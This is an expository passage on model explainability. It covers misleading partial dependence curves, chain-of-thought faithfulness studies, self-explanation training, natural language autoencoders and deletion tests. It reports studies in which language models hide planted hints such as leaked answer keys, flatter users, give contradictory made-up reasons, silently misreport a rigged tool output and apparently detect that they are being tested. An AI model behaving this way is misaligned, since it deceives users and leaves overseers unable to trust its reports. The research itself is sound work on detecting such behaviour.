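A curve also needs a feature whose value means the same thing in every case. Age meets this requirement, but the brightness of a given pixel may come from a husky's ear in one photograph and from snow in the next. A word is usually either present or absent, so its curve would have only two points, and the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. Curves are therefore a poor choice for raw images or text, though they suit tables of measurements.

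### Misleading curves and their readers

A flat partial dependence curve is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, since opposite effects can cancel out and someone may even have flattened the curve deliberately. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) showed that people can manipulate these curves, and Xin and colleagues showed that they can do so to hide discrimination while leaving almost all predictions unchanged. This matters because, under guidance for US state insurance regulators, companies that set prices with tree-based models are expected to supply plots of how each feature relates to the outcome. A regulator who can query the model should check its predictions for real customers as well.

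Even accurate curves can be hard to read once they include interactions. *FINCH* (2025) tested a visual tool that starts with one feature and lets the user add others. The participants were experienced in machine learning, and nearly all already knew partial dependence plots. They quickly understood the display for a single feature, but all of them struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

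Language models can read curves given as lists of numbers. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave curves from additive models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, while GPT-3.5 read only 3. GPT-4 also found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of the 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of the 50 others in that group.

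A language model might ignore the curve and repeat what it learned about the subject in training. To check this, Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It correctly described women as more likely to survive and mentioned the policy of "women and children first". When the team swapped the values for men and women, GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called the finding counterintuitive. GPT-4 also followed the curves when the team inverted a model of iris flowers. These are two hand-picked cases, and the team called its evidence far from conclusive.

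## What does a model's own written account of its answer tell a user?

Text can express things that a map, score, tree or curve cannot. A bank's model could write that it refused a loan because the applicant had changed jobs three times in a year, and that a guarantor would have changed its answer unless the loan was above £50,000. This explanation gives a cause, a condition and an exception, and the applicant can read it without training and ask a follow-up question. But the model could have written the same words if it had refused her because of her postcode, so what she learns depends on how the text relates to the computation behind the refusal.

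### Where the words come from

The oldest approach trains a separate text generator on sentences people wrote. In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues did this for a model that identifies bird species. Their generator received the predicted species and features of the photograph, and learned from people's descriptions of birds. Training also rewarded sentences that distinguished the species from others. In 2018, Park and colleagues collected people's reasons for their answers to questions about pictures, then trained a model to write similar reasons and mark the supporting part of the picture.

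Such a generator is given the answer it has to justify, so its text usually fits the answer. But the people who wrote the training sentences hadn't seen how the classifier worked, so they described the bird or gave their own reasons. If a generator were trained this way for the husky classifier from the first section, its text would probably mention ears and muzzles, as people's explanations do, and omit the snow.

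A language model can explain its answer after giving it, when the explanation is too late to influence the answer. It can also write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model then takes that text as input while it writes the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result. But the answer may not depend on the written steps, and the steps may leave out factors that mattered.

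Finally, a language model can turn another form of explanation into prose, like the one-sentence summaries of important phrases and GPT-4's descriptions of curves in earlier sections. The prose inherits any errors in the scores or curve it describes and can add new ones, as GPT-4 did when it misread some of the curves. The model may also add a reason that isn't in the numbers. For example, the pneumonia model's curve showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Adding "because these patients received better care" would be true, but it would go beyond what the curve shows. Readers can catch such additions if the original plot is displayed beside the prose, but a model's explanation of its own answer comes with no plot to check it against.

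### Planting a hint

Nobody can look inside a large language model and see the true reasons for an answer, so researchers create cases in which they know one of the reasons. They ask a question, add a hint that points to a different answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* made well known a test of whether a model's explanation mentions hints that influenced its answer. In some prompts, the hint was a pattern in the correct answers to the sample questions. Models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, often followed the hints and then wrote plausible arguments for the hinted answers without mentioning the hints.

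Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. One question asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam, it switched to the Hohokam. One response called Mississippian the best fit and then deferred to the professor. Another read more smoothly but falsely asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

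A second language model judged whether each response described the hint's effect, and repeating the professor's opinion did not count. When the professor hint had changed its answer, DeepSeek R1 described the effect 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a model with the same base but without the reasoning training. When the hint was a user objecting and asking "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. Answers also change by chance 1% to 5% of the time, so in some cases where the explanation omitted the hint, the hint may not have caused the change.

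*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, with six kinds of hint written into the prompts. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases, as judged by two methods. One method used a single language model to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to three language models.

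| Hint | Single judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data includes an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

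The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because models often mention the professor without making clear that his opinion decided their answer. Each model's overall rate is also uncertain. Under the single judge, these rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, but one model scored 68.3% with that judge and 98.9% with the other method. DeepSeek R1 scored about 75% in this study, while Chen and colleagues had found 39% in 2025 with similar hints. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. A single percentage from this test therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge produced it.

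Whether the user sees the reasoning or only the final answer matters even more. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

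*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In its experiments, reasoning that never mentioned a hint in the prompt still carried a significant part of the hint's influence on the answer. This is evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know that the hint swayed the model.

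### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might be better on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions instead. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The second question in each pair reversed the first, so one answer must be yes and the other no.

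Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked two questions about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also answered no in 63% of its attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, so a user who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to doubt the answer.

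The team asked each question ten times. It counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length. Claude did slightly worse with a much higher limit, because it sometimes made up reasons for an answer to questions it had declined to answer under the lower limit.

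These models are now old, and the low rates for the reasoning models are encouraging. But the test detects only contradictions, so a model that gave the same false reason every time would pass. The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then base its answer on those facts, as its written account says. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

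*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also looks for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, by changing prompts and checking whether the answers change as the explanation implies. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it found some reasoning that gave the wrong cause and some that made no false claim but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

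### Where would the answer change?

If a model classes a patient as high risk, the doctor might ask what would have to be different for the model to class the patient as low risk. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can answer such questions about their own predictions. They used three simplified datasets, on incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four features. The datasets had few enough possible combinations of values (1,920 for incomes) that the researchers could ask each model about all of them and find exactly where its answer changed.

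They then asked seven models to alter each case so that their own prediction would flip, and checked the altered case in a new conversation. For income predictions, the prediction flipped 97% of the time on average. But the changes were often too large to show how little would have been enough to flip it. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions were the largest house possible, with the maximum area and the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

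When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models changed too little. For incomes, the prediction now flipped only 36% of the time. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest effective change in 15% of cases. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since o3 made no mistakes in a separate test of measuring the size of a change. In the 30 reasoning samples the researchers read from one model, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model were making the decision. Explicit instructions to predict its own answer barely helped.

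Some of the same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion a few months later. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict its answers. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair generally differed in one or two features. One of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

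The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models by 4 to 11 percentage points, closing 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. Perfect prediction was impossible because language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't settle whether a self-explanation is faithful. For one model, a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have closed an estimated 78% of the gap. The explanations closed 36%, so randomness does not account for most of the shortfall.

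The two studies are compatible because the later one set an easier task. An explanation can help a predictor just by indicating which features matter and in which direction. To flip an answer with the smallest possible change, the model has to identify exactly where its answer changes. A doctor could reasonably take "the blood pressure worried me" as a clue, but should run the altered case before relying on "at 110 I would have said low risk". The later study also used newer models, which might do better on the earlier test.

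Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, but the explanation did not mention sex.

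Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so the team replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations closed between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points more of the gap than the replacements did. For the GPT-5 family, they closed 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. The team takes this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent, but outsiders' explanations also provided most of the benefit.

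### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to describe itself correctly, but researchers can train it to do so more accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions and recorded its answers with and without a hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B, reached 58.1%.

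However, the copy was explaining the original model, and training might have changed the copy's own answers, in which case its explanations might be out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined this problem with three tasks: following hints, judging people's behaviour in stories, and refusing requests. They trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing its answers. Some answers changed anyway. When the old and new behaviour had different correct explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in the three tasks, although it had never seen an explanation of that behaviour.

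The team copied activations from one prompt into another to look for a cause. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the answer and the explanation use the same internal information. Without the penalty, the correlation was only 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

Explanations of another model's behaviour also worked as training material. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, only 53% of which were correct for Qwen. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. If this holds more widely, developers could reuse one set of explanations as a model changes, or even across similar models. So far, though, the researchers have trained and tested each model on only one narrow task.

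In these two studies, someone has to ask the model about a particular part of the prompt. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train a model to mention such influences in its reasoning without being asked. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer if a hint were removed from the prompt. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the hint's role clear. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

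In one question, a woman had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested it was no big deal. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the user and gave reasons of its own. After training, it gave the same answer, but wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. The method makes flattery visible to someone who reads the reasoning, but doesn't stop the model from flattering users.

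With planted hints, the method raised the score by about 35 points out of 100. The score is the geometric mean of how often the second model detects a hint that mattered and how often it correctly finds that a hint did not matter. On one dataset, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On more general variations of benchmark questions, such as replacing "most" with "least", the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. It didn't improve on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On two other datasets, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning.

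The training also did little for hints against an answer, such as a note that an option is incorrect. The score for these rose from 53 to 57, while the score for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72. Learning to report one kind of influence therefore doesn't teach a model to report influences in general. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted hints and the general variations, and suggest that training may need a much wider range of examples.

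### When the false account reads better

Fluency makes a false explanation hard to spot. A noisy heat map at least looks unreliable, but a language model can write a clear, well-organised argument for almost any answer.

Training may make this worse. Developers often train language models to write responses that score well with a reward model, which estimates what people would prefer. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to play this role, it gave higher scores to responses that hid a hint than to responses that acknowledged it. A reader who doesn't know that the hint changed the answer may see the honest version as confused, since it argues for one option and then picks another. GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that companies use, so this is indirect evidence.

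Li and colleagues warn that more faithful explanations could still lead people to trust a model too much, and recommend checking self-explanations with experiments on the model when the stakes are high. The bank in the opening example could do this easily by running the application again with a different postcode.

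## What do written descriptions of a model's activations tell a user?

If the bank's model in the last section had refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode, its written account might not have included this. The postcode's influence would still have had to pass through the model's activations. Researchers have tried to describe activations in words, but a person or a second model has to write the descriptions, and either can misread the numbers.

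### Labels for neurons and features

The simplest approach is to label one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single entry in a layer's activations. Researchers run the model on a large collection of texts, pick out the passages where the neuron was most active, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common.

The early results were poor. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, Anthropic researchers graded neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

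The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses each one for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping that their features would be easier to label. An SAE turns an activation h into a long list s of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then turns the list back into an activation. Its training reduces the error

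‖h − W s‖²

where W is the learned dictionary that converts features back into activations. A language model then labels each feature from the examples that activate it most, just as it would label a neuron.

Such a label describes what activates a feature or neuron, which may differ from how that feature or neuron affects the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also list duplicate features and features that vary between training runs among the problems with SAEs.

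### Asking questions about an activation

Someone writes a label before the user arrives, so it may not address her question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. A user can take a few activations from a model that is reading a film review and ask the oracle whether the review is positive. The oracle never sees the review. Its prompt has a placeholder for each activation, and the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

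h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The rescaling makes the added part as long as h, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

The training used about a million examples with known answers. Some questions asked about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to guess the words just before or after the activations. An oracle could do well on all of these by recovering the text the model had read, without learning anything about the model itself.

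To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people. They then took activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracles had therefore extracted some information that was not in the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong. They also did better than earlier tools at recovering words that models had learned to hide, but succeeded only 21% of the time.

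Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they tend to answer even when they have little evidence. The question itself can also influence the answer. If a user asks whether the model represents her as Russian, the oracle may produce a plausible answer from the question alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about 10%.

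### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in a May 2026 paper, describe a model's activations without needing a question. An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing the activation. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from those paragraphs alone.

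Training reduces the average reconstruction error

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, R(z) is the reconstructed activation, and E is the average over many activations and texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. As with the R² scores for SPEX, always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. If the average squared distance between the activations and h̄ is 0.8 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

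A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

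The rest of the training used reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

An NLA can describe something that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the model began writing in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they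 later found such examples.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Why accurate reconstruction doesn't make the text true

The reconstruction error does not depend on whether the text is true or even in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the FVE kept rising, because the reconstructor could still use the text. To check whether the finished NLAs relied on a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using their ordinary meaning. The writing still got worse during training.

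A false statement can also help the reconstructor. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description falsely stated that the text mentioned a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, but the claim still identified the right subject. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction most. Deleting false but related claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones, so training can reward keeping related falsehoods.

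Conversely, a true statement can earn no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, explain this with an activation that is equally likely to point in any of four directions, which one can call north, south, east and west. Without a description, the reconstructor might guess east. Its squared error is then 0, 2, 2 or 4, depending on the true direction, and averages 2. If the description correctly states that the activation points east or west, the error from guessing east is either 0 or 4, which still averages 2. The description has ruled out half the possibilities without improving the score. In general, the best achievable error is

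2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have produced the text z. Only information that changes the length of this average can improve the score.

A description may also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method by Chalnev, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

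### How much the descriptions make up

Anthropic released NLAs for four open models, and Lek and colleagues measured how often the NLAs' descriptions contained fabricated claims. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the original model's input text. In another test, they gave a language model only the description and asked it to answer questions about the text or pick the true continuation from ten candidates.

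| Model described | Claims the text contradicted or did not support | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions can be both useful and unreliable because they often identify the subject correctly but get details wrong. One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it gave were wrong: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

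The first column probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. The judge saw only the preceding text, so it may have marked a claim about what the model predicted would come next as unsupported, even if the activation encoded that prediction.

It is unclear whether more training makes false or unsupported claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two teams studied different models and used different judges, which may explain the difference.

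Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a reward for claims that a language model could confirm from the text. They added it only at the end of training because longer runs with the reward made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. They also found that reconstruction is a poor guide to usefulness. Early in training, descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written, but they later became worse while reconstruction continued to improve.

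Even so, the descriptions can contain information the model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear in more capable models.

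### Rules for reading the descriptions

Anthropic's researchers read NLA descriptions for their themes instead of trusting individual details. They give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, check claims against the original text where possible, and look for independent evidence before relying on a conclusion. Their measurements support the first two habits, since claims about themes were true more often than specific claims, and recurring claims were true more often than isolated ones.

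They applied these rules to a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The correct answer to a calculation was 491, but the researchers had rigged the calculation tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and results from a separate method that traces influence between SAE features supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, but did not conclude that it had planned to deceive the user.

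The evidence for the reading rules comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to test. In some safety tests, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test although it never wrote this down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts the rate of such suspicion in the descriptions at 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they strengthened an "I am being tested" direction in the activations and fell when they weakened it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique, accepts that some internal state differs between tests and real use. Such a state could exist without the model having the particular thought in the description.

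### Editing the description to change the answer

A more direct test is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", which it normally completed with "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the results:

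Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activation at the line break, which worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The added direction may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment addressed this objection. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction.

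This is better evidence that the description matched something the model was using. But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Each experiment also tested only the edited words, so the other claims in those descriptions could be false.

### Choosing words for an image classifier

An image classifier can't produce text, so a written explanation has to come from another model. TEXTER, a method Yamauchi first released in December 2025, selects short phrases from a list. This prevents it from making up a name, as an NLA can, but also limits it to those phrases.

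TEXTER uses integrated gradients to find the six neurons or SAE features that contributed most to the predicted class. It then generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly. Finally, it uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to compare this picture with about 130 candidate phrases, and returns the closest ones. For a photograph of a cat, an earlier method that used the features of the whole image returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

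The SAE matters most for image transformers. For one of them, 99% of the artificial pictures made from SAE features received the original prediction, compared with 11% of those made from ordinary neurons. For standard convolutional networks, ordinary neurons worked slightly better than SAE features.

It is less certain whether the phrases are faithful. In the main comparison, Yamauchi scored each method's phrases by how well they matched TEXTER's own artificial pictures, which favours TEXTER. With the original photographs, the earlier method scored higher, though a good description of a photograph does not necessarily explain the prediction.

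A fairer test located the image region matching each phrase, then measured how the class score changed as those regions were added to a blank image. TEXTER did best on all five classifiers, but its lead over random phrases from the same list was only 0.008 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test works poorly when different phrases refer to the same region, as "cat body" and "striped pattern" do.

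Two other models generate the candidates, which describe what usually distinguishes the class and what is visible in the photograph. Like ConEx, TEXTER can therefore miss an unexpected cue such as a watermark.

### Are the neurons readable already?

SAEs and NLAs add a second network between the user and the model. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argues that the second network is mostly unnecessary because individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed.

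His case begins with an early image classifier that seemed to show superposition. He attributes its confusing neurons to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also thinks that neurons that appear to have unrelated functions often started with one function and expanded to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

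Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs, if one counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

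Later work gives him some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to his essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. By this standard, the "John" neuron has one clear function, even though the texts that activate it have little in common.

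Others doubt that readable neurons would make models much easier to understand. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

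Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer together. In one model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a correct label, a user who wanted to know why a model chose one word could have to read hundreds of labels for each layer.

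## How can one check that an explanation is true to the model?

A heat map, a neuron label or a paragraph can look convincing and still misdescribe the model, so researchers want tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automatic tests proposed in 362 papers into 41 groups. Faithfulness was the most common target. Nobody has the correct explanation of a trained network to compare with, so every test has to rely on an assumption instead.

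### Removing the most important features first

If a heat map has picked out the pixels that mattered, removing those pixels should make the model's score collapse. The deletion test measures how quickly this happens. One replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value such as black, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left, and records the model's score each time. The result is the area under the curve of scores, which for d features one can calculate as an average:

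deletion = (1/d) × [f(x without the top 1) + f(x without the top 2) + … + f(x without all d)]

Lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so higher is better.

For example, suppose a model's score is 4a + 3b + 2c + d, and a case has a = 1, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 3. The features contribute 4, 6, 8 and 3, which add up to 21. A map of contributions ranks the features c, b, a, d. A gradient map shows the weights instead, so it ranks the features a, b, c, d.

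With zero as the neutral value, removing features in the order of their contributions lowers the score from 21 to 13, 7, 3 and 0, an average of 5.75 over the four removals. Removing them in the gradient's order gives 17, 11, 3 and 0, an average of 7.75. The contribution map does better on this deletion test, where a lower average is better, and on insertion, where a higher average is better (15.25 against 13.25).

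These tests use only the order of the features. If the map had given c an attribution of 800 instead of 8, the test results would be the same. Bodria and colleagues describe a related measure that uses the sizes of the attributions by correlating them with the model's performance as features are removed.

### What counts as removing a feature

Deletion assumes that the replacement value takes away a feature's information and does nothing else. But the winner in the example depends on that value. Suppose one "removes" a feature by lowering it by 1 instead of setting it to zero:

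| Replacement | Order of removal | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Contributions: c, b, a, d | 13, 7, 3, 0 | 5.75 |
| Zero | Gradient: a, b, c, d | 17, 11, 3, 0 | 7.75 |
| Lower by 1 | Contributions: c, b, a, d | 19, 16, 12, 11 | 14.5 |
| Lower by 1 | Gradient: a, b, c, d | 17, 14, 12, 11 | 13.5 |

The gradient map now wins, because the effect of lowering a feature by 1 is exactly its weight.

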